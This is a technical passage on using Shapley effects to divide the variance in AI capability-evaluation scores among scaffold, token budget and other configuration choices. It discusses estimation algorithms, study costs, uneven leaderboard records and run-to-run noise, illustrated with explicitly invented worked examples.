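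Broto and colleagues compared the approaches on a linear function of ten correlated Gaussian inputs, with 54,000 evaluations per estimate and 1,000 repetitions. Working through every group of inputs did better than sampling random orderings, and did best with double Monte Carlo. But the number of groups doubles with each additional input. Ten inputs have a manageable 1,022 groups, excluding the empty and full ones, but twenty have more than a million, which makes random orderings the practical option.

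### Goda's algorithm

Both procedures estimate two group values separately and subtract one from the other. If an input matters little, the two values are nearly equal, and random error can easily exceed the difference. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) estimates the difference directly.

For independent inputs, the algorithm draws two configurations $x$ and $y$ and a random ordering. It starts from $x$ and replaces one input at a time with its value from $y$, evaluating the score after each replacement. If a replacement changes the score from $F^-$ to $F^+$, the input gets the contribution

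$$\Bigl(f(x)-\frac{F^-+F^+}{2}\Bigr)\bigl(F^--F^+\bigr).$$

This is the change in half the squared distance from the starting score. Suppose $x$ is the simple scaffold with the small budget and $y$ is the extended scaffold with the large one. Changing the scaffold first raises the score from 10 to 20, and then changing the budget raises it to 50. The scaffold's contribution is $(10-15)(10-20)=50$ and the budget's is $(10-35)(20-50)=750$. They sum to 800, half the squared difference between 10 and 50. In the balanced version of the example, averaging over many draws and both orderings gives the correct values of 59.4 for the scaffold and 159.4 for the budget.

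One pass through $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ test runs and produces a contribution for every input, so three choices need four. The spread of the contributions across passes also gives a standard error, without repeating the whole study. On a test function with ten inputs, the total squared error was about a tenth of that of Song and colleagues' algorithm at nearly the same cost. The improvement was greatest for unimportant inputs. For the least important one, the older algorithm gave a negative estimate, which is impossible for a true Shapley effect. (Goda's estimates can also be negative, but this is less likely when the error shrinks with the effect.)

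The replacement step is the coordinate swap that fails when inputs are correlated. For dependent inputs, Goda suggests that at each step the evaluator draw new values for all the inputs replaced so far, conditional on those still unchanged from $x$. In the example, the first step draws a scaffold given the small budget, and the second draws a new scaffold and a new budget together from $P$. This still takes $d+1$ test runs, and the estimates remain unbiased. But the second step discards the scaffold from the first, so the two runs no longer differ in only one input. This adds noise to the difference between their scores, which the algorithm was designed to measure precisely.

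### When conditional draws are hard to make

In October 2026, Hirono and Goda addressed both this noise and the harder problem of conditional distributions that nobody can sample directly. The harder problem arises when $P$ describes a process. For example, an evaluator might model how laboratories work by drawing the available engineering time, then a scaffold that depends on it, and then a token budget that depends on both. It is easy to generate whole configurations in that order, but drawing an engineering time that fits a given token budget requires reversing the process, and there may be no simple formula for that.

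Their method samples from each conditional distribution with a Markov chain, a sequence of configurations in which each one is a random modification of the last. They choose the modifications so that the chain's long-run distribution is that conditional distribution. A chain that stops after finitely many steps still depends partly on where it started, which biases the estimate.

To remove the bias, they run a second chain with the same starting point and rules, one step behind the first. Let $Z_t$ and $\widetilde Z_t$ be the two chains, $h$ the quantity to average, and $\tau$ the first time that $Z_t = \widetilde Z_{t-1}$. The corrected estimate from step $k$ is

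$$H_k = h(Z_k) + \sum_{t=k+1}^{\tau-1}\bigl[h(Z_t)-h(\widetilde Z_{t-1})\bigr].$$

At any given step, the two chains have the same distribution, so each term in the sum equals, on average, the change in the first chain's expected value from one step to the next. Adding up these changes takes the estimate from its value at step $k$ to its long-run value. The chains share their random numbers, so they stay together once they meet. Every later term is then zero, so a finite calculation removes the whole bias.

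The chains for successive groups in an ordering also use the same random numbers. This tends to keep neighbouring scores close and reduces the noise in their differences, which restores some of the advantage that Goda's algorithm loses when inputs are dependent.

Hirono and Goda prove that the estimated contributions, in units of variance, are unbiased if the chains converge and always meet and the terms have finite averages. Under stronger conditions on the meeting times, the estimates also have finite variance, and a separate condition keeps the expected amount of computation finite. The proof doesn't extend to the percentages, because dividing by an estimated total variance introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of repetitions grows.

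The first test has eight two-valued inputs arranged in a ring, each influencing its neighbours. The exact variance is 3.371. Short chains without the correction averaged 3.278, nearly 3% too low, and repeating the calculation does not remove this error. The corrected estimates averaged 3.370, and all eight contributions were within 1.6 standard errors of their exact values. In a flood model and a model of a two-phase material, sharing random numbers across groups cut the variance of the estimated contributions by roughly 60–78%.

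The correction isn't always worthwhile. In the flood model, short uncorrected chains were about as accurate as corrected ones for the same amount of computation, or slightly more accurate, because the correction adds noise. In the ring example, a pick-freeze method with exact conditional draws achieved the same accuracy with less than a third of the evaluations. An evaluator with a table of probabilities can always make exact conditional draws, so the new method is mainly for evaluators who have a generating process but can't practically turn it into a table.

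### Running every configuration

Hirono and Goda checked their ring results against exact values, which they computed by enumerating all 256 configurations of the eight two-valued inputs. Their method used about 475,000 evaluations for each estimate at the largest sample size. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm on a function that takes almost no computation to evaluate, but it would make no sense for an evaluator, who could run each of the 256 configurations once and look up the scores.

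Even in the two-choice example, double Monte Carlo needs about 150 draws, or 450 test runs, to estimate the remaining variance of 104 with a standard error of 10. There are only four configurations, so sampling would repeatedly test configurations whose scores the evaluator already had.

In the exact method, the evaluator runs every feasible configuration on the same tasks and treats each configuration's average result as its expected score. The evaluator then chooses $P$ and, for each group of choices, computes the conditional average scores and their variance. With three choices, a spreadsheet can calculate the six group variances and the total variance, then convert them into shares with the subset formula. This method has no error from sampling configurations, but the scores are still noisy.

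It also lets the evaluator change $P$ afterwards. The table adds a middle budget of 10 million tokens to the invented example and weights the same six scores in two ways.

| Scaffold | Budget (tokens) | Expected score (invented) | Equal weights | Correlated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 million | 10% | 1/6 | 0.30 |
| Simple | 10 million | 20% | 1/6 | 0.15 |
| Simple | 50 million | 30% | 1/6 | 0.05 |
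| Extended | 2 million | 20% | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| Extended | 10 million | 35% | 1/6 | 0.15 |
| Extended | 50 million | 50% | 1/6 | 0.30 |

With the correlated weights, scaffold alone explains 189.1 squared points, budget alone explains 223.9, and both together explain 262.2. The scaffold's share is therefore

$$\frac{1}{262.2}\times\frac{189.1+(262.2-223.9)}{2} = 43.4\%,$$

and the budget gets 56.6%. With equal weights, the same scores give 35.4% and 64.6%. An evaluator who isn't sure which distribution is right can publish the scores and let readers apply their own. The only restriction is that $P$ can't give any probability to a configuration that nobody ran.

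### What a full study would cost

A study with two prompt formats, two scaffolds and three budgets has twelve configurations and would cost roughly $42,600 to run, or about $3,550 per configuration. This estimate assumes 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five attempts at each, as in the data that McFadyen and colleagues used. It also assumes about $10 per attempt, the average for 50-million-token attempts in AISI's study with Irregular.

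This total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. AISI's figure comes from models released up to November 2025, and newer models may have different prices or use more of their allowance. Costs also vary by task, and Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. If every attempt cost $60, the upper limit AISI reported, the twelve configurations would cost $255,600. Neither total includes building a second scaffold and getting it to run properly. METR's two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning suggest that staff time could cost about as much as the tokens.

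A government institute or a large developer can probably afford $42,600 for an important model. Spending that much on every release is harder to justify, particularly when there is less than a week for testing.

The cost grows quickly with the number of choices. Ten two-way choices make 1,024 configurations, which would cost about $3.6 million at $3,550 each. At that scale, an evaluator has to sample or drop the choices that seem least likely to matter. Sampling is also expensive if each draw needs a full test run. The 54,000 evaluations in Broto and colleagues' comparison would cost about $190 million at the same rate.

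### Several budgets from one long attempt

Evaluators can use McFadyen and colleagues' method to recover the scores at smaller token budgets from one long attempt, so they don't need separate test runs for each budget. In the twelve-configuration study, the evaluator would run only the four combinations of format and scaffold, each with 50 million tokens, and read the scores at 2 and 10 million from the same attempts. At $3,550 per combination, this would cost $14,200.

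The saving is smaller than it looks, because attempts capped at 2 million tokens would have cost much less than $10. The more important benefit is that every scaffold automatically gets a score at every budget, including the pairings that evaluators tend to skip, so scaffold and budget are fully crossed. If the question is about what laboratories usually do, the evaluator can reintroduce the correlation between them through $P$.

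Reading scores for smaller budgets off runs set up for a larger one limits what those scores mean. The score at 2 million tokens comes from a scaffold set up for 50 million and stopped early. A team that planned for 2 million might have configured the scaffold differently, for example by leaving out compaction. The method also credits an attempt from the moment it first reaches its best result, so the curve can never fall as the budget grows. This is harmless for capture-the-flag tasks, since a captured flag stays captured, but it is less suitable for open-ended answers. McFadyen and colleagues found that on HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

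A more serious problem arises if the agent is told its budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of the tool calls they had used and had left, and brief advice on how to use them. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of questions correctly with a limit of ten calls per tool and no counter. With the counter and the same limit, it answered 12.8% correctly, about the same as the 12.6% it achieved without a counter at a limit of 100 calls per tool.

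For agents without the counter, raising the limit from 30 to 100 tool calls increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues limited tool calls rather than tokens, the gains were a few points at most, and they didn't compare a long attempt cut short with one planned to be short from the start. Still, the experiment shows that telling an agent about its budget can change its score even when the budget stays the same.

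*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the agent its remaining token count after every step and requires it to state how many tokens it will use on the next step, keep to that number, and then plan again. An agent with 50 million tokens left would presumably explore more at the start than one with 2 million, so the first 2 million tokens of its attempt wouldn't show what it could do with a budget of only 2 million. That prompt also counts only the tokens the agent generates, whereas AISI's limits include everything the model reads, so the same nominal budget can mean quite different amounts of work.

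An evaluator who wants to get results for several budgets from one attempt should therefore keep the limit out of the prompt and the tool output, and say so in the report. If the agents under study would normally know their budgets, each budget needs its own attempts, and the number of test runs goes back up from four to twelve.

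## Do the estimates hold when only existing, uneven records are available?

Shapley effects estimated from past evaluations can be accurate for the configurations in the record, but they give no information about combinations that nobody ran. They also require the record to be a fair sample of what evaluators do, and public records often aren't. The best evidence on this comes from coding benchmarks, where Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found that scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variance in coding agents' ability on a public leaderboard. Among the runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the figure was 14%.

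### Estimating shares from a record

A given-data estimator uses only an existing sample of inputs and outputs. When a record has just a few configurations and several runs of each, the evaluator can use the proportion of runs in each configuration as $P$, average the scores within each configuration, and calculate the shares exactly, as in a planned experiment. This stops working when a choice is numerical. The token budgets in a public record might be 1.9, 2.5 and 3.2 million, with no two runs alike, so there are no groups to average over.

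Broto and colleagues get round this by treating runs with similar settings as if the settings were identical. To estimate the variance that remains after learning the budget, their method:

1. picks a run at random from the record;
2. finds the three runs with the closest budgets, counting the picked run as one of them;
3. calculates the sample variance of the three scores;
4. repeats this for many runs and averages the results.

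This method is double Monte Carlo with neighbouring runs in place of conditional draws. It follows the same steps for every group of inputs, except that it matches runs on whichever inputs are known. The subset formula then turns the estimates into shares.

Broto and colleagues prove that these shares converge to the true Shapley effects as the record and the number of picks grow. The theorem assumes that the runs are independent draws from $P$, that the score is bounded, that the method breaks ties between equally close runs at random, and that $P$ has a bounded density that is continuous almost everywhere. Of these conditions, independence is the hard one to meet. A percentage score is always bounded. The density condition holds automatically when every choice has a finite number of levels, because the density is then a table of probabilities, some of which can be zero.

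The theorem doesn't establish how large the record has to be. For numerical inputs, Broto and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, under stronger conditions that rule out gaps in the data. With $N$ runs, the bound shrinks at a rate close to $N^{-1/2}$ for a group value that fixes one input, and close to $N^{-1/4}$ for one that fixes two. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many runs in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second.

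The same method can handle categorical choices such as scaffolds, since two runs either match or they don't. With enough exact matches, the method correctly picks among them at random. It is harder to decide how far apart non-matching runs are. For example, a budget of 10 million tokens is much closer to 2 million than to 50 million if distance is measured in tokens. The two are equally far away if distance is measured in the logarithm of tokens, because each differs from 10 million by a factor of five. The true Shapley effects are the same on either scale, but the nearest-neighbour estimates may differ.

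In Broto and colleagues' simulations with ten correlated inputs, estimates from a record of 10,000 points were nearly as accurate as estimates from the known distribution. Their results imply a typical error of about 2.7 percentage points per share with the record and 2.4 with the known distribution. However, nobody is likely to have 10,000 evaluations of one model on one dangerous-capability test.

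They also applied the method to 1,041 measurements of ozone in the air, with nine inputs that included the measuring station and whether the day was a holiday. The inputs explained only about 57% of the variation, but the method assumes they determine the output completely. So they fitted three different statistical models to the data and analysed the models' predictions instead. All three gave similar results, with temperature and an existing ozone forecast having by far the largest shares. This agreement is reassuring, although the shares strictly describe variation in the predictions rather than in the measured ozone.

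### Small records

When a record is small, even the nearest runs may be far apart. Cho and Joseph explain that if three neighbouring runs have noticeably different budgets, their scores differ partly because of the budgets, and the method counts that difference as variance that the budget leaves unexplained. This error always raises the estimate of the unexplained variance.

The same thing happens with categorical choices when a configuration has too few runs. Suppose a record has 20 runs in the proportions of the invented example with correlation 0.6. Eight runs have the simple scaffold and small budget and score 10%, eight have the extended scaffold and large budget and score 50%, and each mixed pairing has two runs. Every run gets its expected score, and prompt format has no effect, so no variance should remain once the scaffold and budget are known. But a run with a mixed pairing has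 only one other exact match, so its three nearest neighbours, counting itself, must include a run with a different scaffold or budget. For the simple scaffold with the large budget, the three scores would be 30%, 30% and either 10% or 50%.

The method's estimate of the remaining variance, averaged over the whole record, would be 30 squared points, or 9% of the total. This would give prompt format a Shapley effect of about 3%, when the correct figure is zero. The table method avoids the problem here because it never mixes configurations.

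Cho and Joseph report errors for records of 100 to 500 points, using a noisy test function with ten inputs, only five of which affect the output. They estimated proportional marginal effects, which divide the variance differently, so their figures are only a rough guide to Shapley effects. The nearest-neighbour method assigned roughly 29% to 84% of the total to the wrong inputs, depending on the setting. More data didn't reliably help. At the highest correlation, the error rose from 75% with 100 points to 84% with 500.

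Fitting a local straight line through the neighbours, along with some other corrections, reduced those two errors to 13% and 6%. Fitting a line makes sense for token budgets but can't help with scaffolds, which have no natural order.

### Surrogate models

Another option is to fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score for any configuration, and then analyse the surrogate as if it were the evaluation. This can work well with little data if the inputs are independent. *ShapleyX* (Bennett) describes a software package that estimates Shapley effects by fitting polynomials. With 256 samples of a function of six inputs, all six estimates were within 1.3 percentage points of the exact values, but three of the six 95% confidence intervals missed the exact value. The intervals came from resampling, which measures the variation between samples but not the error from fitting the wrong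 kind of curve.

The paper promotes the package for correlated inputs but uses the formula for independent ones. Bennett leaves direct modelling of dependence to future work. Even with a perfect fit, the formula would give the scaffold roughly 27% and the budget 73% in the invented example with correlation 0.6. These are close to the shares in a balanced experiment, but the correct shares are 40% and 60%.

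*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) gives a method for estimating first-order Sobol' indices from records that were not designed for sensitivity analysis. The method trains a surrogate on part of the record. It then sets one input to the same value in every remaining row, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for about a hundred values gives a curve. The estimated index for that input is the variance of the curve divided by the variance of the predictions. Vannucci proves that the estimate converges to the true index if the inputs are independent and the surrogate becomes accurate as the data grow.

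When inputs are correlated, the method does not estimate Shapley effects. In the invented example with correlation 0.6, even a perfect surrogate would give the scaffold 17%, although its Shapley effect is 40% and its first-order index is 68%. The calculation gives both scaffolds the same mix of budgets. This is the coordinate swap that also gives wrong estimates when evaluators sample new runs. To estimate Shapley effects, an evaluator would have to combine the surrogate's predictions with the record's conditional distributions.

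The estimates also depend on the choice of surrogate. In one of Vannucci's simulations, a single input determined the output apart from noise, so its index should have been 100%. A random forest gave 65%, boosted trees 105% and a neural network 109%. Figures above 100% are possible because the index is no longer a share when inputs are correlated. On health data from 4,178 people, the share of predicted blood-pressure variation due to age ranged from 40% with boosted trees to 64% with a random forest. An evaluator with a few dozen runs should expect at least as much disagreement between surrogates.

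### Repeated and selected runs

Evaluation records usually violate the independence assumption because one laboratory contributes many runs with the same setup. Suppose an evaluator already knows all four expected scores in the example and needs the record only to estimate $P$. With 100 independent runs, the scaffold's share has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the 100 runs come from 20 laboratories that each repeat one configuration five times, the standard error is about 5.7 points, the same as with 20 independent runs.

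Repetition also affects what the shares mean. Weighting every run equally gives a laboratory that publishes 50 results ten times the weight of one that publishes five. This is right for explaining differences between published scores, but describing how a typical laboratory works requires weighting the laboratories equally.

Selective publication is harder to fix. Suppose evaluators publish only a quarter of their results for the simple scaffold with the small budget, because a score of 10% isn't very interesting, and publish all their other results. The scaffold's Shapley effect is then 34% in the published record, compared with 40% across all the tests run. Collecting more published results would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 34%. Someone who knew the publication rates could reweight the record, but outsiders rarely know them.

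A laboratory may also run one configuration several times and publish the best result. This raises the configuration's apparent score and distorts its frequency in the records, and readers cannot tell from the published score how many attempts there were.

### Combinations that nobody ran

Suppose nobody ever runs the extended scaffold with the small budget, and the record is otherwise as follows.

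| Scaffold | Budget | Expected score (invented) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Small | 10% | 0.4 |
| Simple | Large | 30% | 0.2 |
| Extended | Small | Unknown | 0 |
| Extended | Large | 50% | 0.4 |

The formula that Owen and Prieur derived for three configurations shows what the shares depend on here. Start from the configuration that differs from each of the other two in only one choice, here the simple scaffold with the large budget, and let $p_0$ be its probability. Changing only the first input changes the score by $\Delta_1$ and leads to a configuration with probability $p_1$. Changing only the second changes it by $\Delta_2$ and leads to one with probability $p_2$. After some rearrangement, the first input's Shapley effect is

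$$\text{Sh}_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{p_0}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{p_1\Delta_1^2}{1-p_2} - \frac{p_2\Delta_2^2}{1-p_1}\right)\right].$$

In the example, switching to the extended scaffold raises the score by 20 points, and switching to the small budget lowers it by 20. Both resulting configurations have probability 0.4, so the two terms in the inner brackets cancel and each choice gets 50%. The missing score doesn't appear in the formula, so its value wouldn't change this result.

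But an evaluator planning a balanced experiment, with all four configurations equally likely, would need the missing score, and the shares would depend heavily on it.

| Missing score | Scaffold's share if balanced | Budget's share if balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 20% | 27% | 73% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 81% | 19% |
| 50% | 86% | 14% |

If the extended scaffold is never worse than the simple one, and the large budget is never worse than the small one, the missing score must lie between 10% and 50%. The scaffold's balanced share could then be anything from 14% to 86%. Every value in that range is consistent with the same record and the same Shapley effects of 50% each.

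A surrogate will predict the missing score, but its form determines the prediction. A surrogate that adds a scaffold effect to a budget effect predicts 30%. A decision tree that splits the record by budget first predicts 10%, because the only small-budget runs in the record scored 10%. A tree that splits by scaffold first predicts 50%. Both trees fit the existing data perfectly, but they imply balanced shares at opposite ends of the possible range.

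The reason for a gap also matters. If the extended scaffold can't run on the small budget, for instance because its instructions use up all the tokens, no score is missing and the 50% figures are complete. If laboratories choose not to run that combination, the figures reflect their habits. A gap can also arise by chance. In the example with correlation 0.6, each mixed pairing makes up 10% of all evaluations, but a record of 20 independent runs has a 23% chance of missing at least one of the two.

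### A leaderboard where models and scaffolds rarely cross

Bulut's study shows how these problems look in a real record. It covers 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and asks how much of the variation in results belongs to the language model and how much to the scaffold. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Each run has an ability made up of three parts:

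$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{run } a \text{ solves task } j)}{\Pr(\text{run } a \text{ fails task } j)} = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_a - b_j,$$

where $b_j$ is the difficulty of the task. The pair term $\delta_a$ is whatever the model and scaffold don't explain separately. Bulut treats the three parts as independent random quantities and estimates a variance for each. The table gives each part's percentage of their sum, with 95% bootstrap intervals where the study reports them.

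| Record | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model | 109 | 68 | 24 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81 (54–93) | 14 (2–39) | 5 (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88 (82–93) | 8 (4–14) | 4 (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91 | 5 | 4 |

The split between model and scaffold effects for all 166 SWE-bench runs is unreliable, because 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, a good result could be due to either, and the statistical method divides the credit according to its assumptions about how model and scaffold effects are distributed.

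To find runs that can settle the question, Bulut repeatedly removed any run whose model appeared with only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until no such runs remained. That left 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. The scaffold's share fell to 14%, but that may not be the right figure for the whole leaderboard. The interval runs from 2% to 39%, which just includes the original 38%, and the remaining runs have a different mix of models. The estimated scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model variance tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. Even if the scaffold variance had stayed at 1.19, the scaffold's share would have dropped to 18%.

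Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, provides better evidence. More than half of its models appear in several scaffolds, most runs made five attempts per task, and the benchmark's developers ran many models in one reference scaffold. The shares hardly change between the full record and the crossed runs. The model effects Bulut estimated without the reference scaffold still had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' abilities in it.

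These percentages are random-effects shares, not Shapley effects. They describe ability on a log-odds scale rather than variance in scores, and they treat model and scaffold effects as independent. If developers tend to put their best models in their best scaffolds, leaderboard scores vary more. Shapley effects would divide this extra variance between model and scaffold, but the random-effects shares leave it out.

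The small scaffold shares also don't mean that an evaluator can ignore the scaffold. They are small relative to the differences between models, and a dangerous-capability evaluation usually concerns one model. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, the scaffold and pair variances together give a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the log-odds scale. For a task that a given model solves half the time, an improvement of that size would raise its chance of success to about 75%. On Terminal-Bench, the equivalent figure is about 64%. (Some of this is noise, which the pair term also includes.)

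Bulut wrote the paper partly because two earlier studies of coding agents disagreed. *Agent Psychometrics* (2026) reported that model and scaffold abilities add, with no interaction between specific models and scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), which used the same SWE-bench submissions as Bulut, found that the ranking of scaffolds changes from one model to another. In six of its nine comparisons, the gap between two scaffolds differed significantly between models, and changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 30 percentage points.

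Bulut finds that interactions exist but are small. The pair term was statistically necessary on both benchmarks, yet it accounted for only 4–5% of the variance among crossed runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's agent, while GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent and 38–39% in two other scaffolds. But two models switched order between two scaffolds in only 2 of 15 comparisons. This seems a fair way to reconcile the studies, since a rule that predicts most results well can still fail badly for a few pairs.

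The pair term, however, combines interaction with differences not recorded in the labels, such as scaffold versions, prompts and attempt budgets. Repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than measurement error can explain. These data can't be used to separate the effect of scaffold from that of budget, because the analysis has no budget variable.

### Checking a record before using it

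The easiest check is to compare the detailed results with the scores that evaluators reported. Bulut could do this for 41 of the original 168 SWE-bench runs and found two broken files. One marked every task as failed, although the run's reported score was 69.6%. Leaving those two files in would have increased the pair variance more than fivefold. The other 127 runs had no reported score.

Next, an evaluator should count the runs in each configuration and the laboratories that contributed them. Thirty runs from one laboratory are less informative than ten runs from ten laboratories. Comparisons that involve a configuration with no runs depend on guesswork, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish a real interaction from chance.

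Bulut's pruning procedure then finds the crossed part of the record. The three-configuration example above has none. The extended scaffold appears with only one budget, so the procedure removes its runs first. That leaves the large budget with only one scaffold, and the pruning continues until no runs remain. In other records, the evaluator also has to check that the runs that survive pruning form a single connected group, because pruning can leave intact a record split into separate blocks of small and large budgets, with no scaffold connecting them.

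If the shares change a lot between the crossed part and the full record, at least one set is misleading for the question at hand. Comparing the variances as well as the shares also helps, since a share can fall only because something else became more variable.

Simulation can show whether the method would recover the right answer from an uneven record. The evaluator treats the fitted scores and probabilities as true, generates many artificial records from them, and re-estimates the shares from each. Bulut simulated 160 leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, in which 30% or 60% of the possible model–scaffold pairs had runs. The method recovered the variances reasonably well, but its 95% intervals for untried pairs were somewhat too narrow and contained the true ability only 82–92% of the time. Running more of the pairs improved the results, while adding tasks made little difference.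 For a very uneven record, the artificial versions should have the same empty cells and repeated submissions as the real one, or the simulation will be too optimistic.

An evaluator who relies on a surrogate can also test it by hiding some runs and predicting their scores. For 36 hidden SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere, but never together, Bulut's predictions were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Predicting each run from the average of the same model's other runs gave an average error of 7.2 points. Errors of this size can greatly change the estimated shares when a surrogate fills gaps. In the invented example, if the missing score were 20% and the surrogate could be off by seven points either way, the scaffold's estimated share in a balanced experiment would range from 17% to 43%.

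Finally, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole laboratories. The evaluator draws laboratories at random with replacement, keeps each one's runs together, and recalculates the shares. In the earlier example with 20 laboratories and five identical runs from each, resampling single runs would give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the scaffold's share, less than half the correct figure. With only four or five laboratories, even this method is unreliable, because there are too few to show how much laboratories differ.

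Resampling also can't produce a configuration that is missing from the record, so even a narrow interval leaves out the uncertainty about untried combinations. Often the best remedy is to run the missing configuration. At the rough prices given earlier, testing the extended scaffold on the small budget would cost less than $3,550 and would replace a range of 14% to 86% with an estimate.

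## How does randomness from tasks and repeated runs distort the shares?

Randomness in the scores makes all estimates of the Shapley effects imprecise and biases some of them towards equal shares. The bias is often small, and an evaluator can correct for it, so imprecision is the bigger problem. In the invented example with correlation 0.6, each share would have a standard error of about eight percentage points with 50 attempts per configuration.

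### Tasks, runs and grading

A score could have come out differently because the evaluator chose other tasks, because the model did better or worse on the same tasks, or because the grader marked an attempt wrongly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two with the law of total variance. With $N$ tasks and $R$ attempts at each, the average score in one configuration has variance

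$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NR},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ is the variance of the success rate from task to task, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the second term.

Suppose a model solves half of its attempts on a test of 50 tasks drawn from a larger pool. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, all the variance in its score is between runs, and making ten attempts per task instead of one cuts that variance from 50 squared percentage points to 5. If it always solves half of the tasks in the pool and never solves the rest, the variance comes from which tasks are drawn and stays at 50 however often the evaluator repeats the test.

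Whether the first term counts as an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. So far, the expected score $f$ has corresponded to benchmark accuracy, with the tasks fixed. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would do against computer systems outside the test needs generalized accuracy, and has to include the variance from the choice of tasks.

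Grading error can be random or consistent. Random slips average out with more attempts, like run-to-run variation, but a grader that misreads a certain kind of answer will misread it every time. A consistent error need not change the shares. If a grader misses 10% of successes in every configuration, all the scores shrink by the same factor and all the explained variances by its square, so the shares stay the same. The shares can change when the error depends on the configuration. Suppose the grader misses a fifth of successes with the extended scaffold only, perhaps because compaction has removed the evidence. The scores of 20% and 50% become 16% and 40%, and the scaffold's share drops from 40.3% to 32.4%. Extra runs would not reveal this error, but reading transcripts might.

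### How large is run-to-run variation?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change an early token, which then changes the rest of the attempt.

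Run-to-run noise accounts for a larger share of the variance when the scaffold has a smaller effect on scores. At its usual temperature, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. If the two scaffolds are equally likely, run-to-run noise makes up less than 1% of the variance in its single-run scores. For DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 31.4% and 34.4%, noise makes up about 40%.

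Scores on smaller task sets are noisier. If the variance per task stayed the same, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 4 points on 71 tasks, or 1.8 points with five attempts at each task. Neither scaffold used compaction, so these data don't show whether summarising the history adds randomness to long attempts.

Single tasks are noisier still. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked agents to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. They crossed five choices, including how much the agent was told, its time limit and its underlying model, which made 432 configurations per task, and ran each configuration five times. On the three tasks where the specialist model beat the language model, configurations explained 39.4% of the variance in the scores of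 completed runs. Excluding runs that did little better than a trivial answer raised this to 46.1%. Averaging five runs per configuration would raise the 46.1% to about 81%, by the usual formula for independent runs.

Those figures leave out runs that never submitted an answer, and these were common. Across the four tasks in the main experiment, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. A hacking test would normally count an unfinished attempt as a failure, and counting these runs that way could change both the noise and the shares. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other causes of such variation, including ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors and timeouts.

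### Why the two value functions stop agreeing

Explained variance and remaining variance lead to the same Shapley effects when the inputs determine the output completely. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, state that a value function must assign zero to the empty group of inputs and the whole variance of the output to the full group. With noise, explained variance assigns the full group less than the whole variance, and remaining variance assigns the empty group more than zero.

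In the example with correlation 0.6, suppose a test run consists of 50 independent pass-or-fail attempts at equally hard tasks. The observed score is $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $f(100-f)/50$ in squared percentage points.

| Scaffold | Budget | Expected score (invented) | Probability | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Small | 10% | 0.4 | 18 |
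| Simple | Large | 30% | 0.1 | 42 |
| Extended | Small | 20% | 0.1 | 32 |
| Extended | Large | 50% | 0.4 | 50 |

Weighted by the probabilities, the noise variance averages 34.6, so the variance of the observed scores is $329 + 34.6 = 363.6$.

Explained variance excludes the noise. Knowing the scaffold still explains 225, knowing the budget 289, and knowing both 329. The two choices together therefore explain less than the total variance, and their shares sum to 90.5%.

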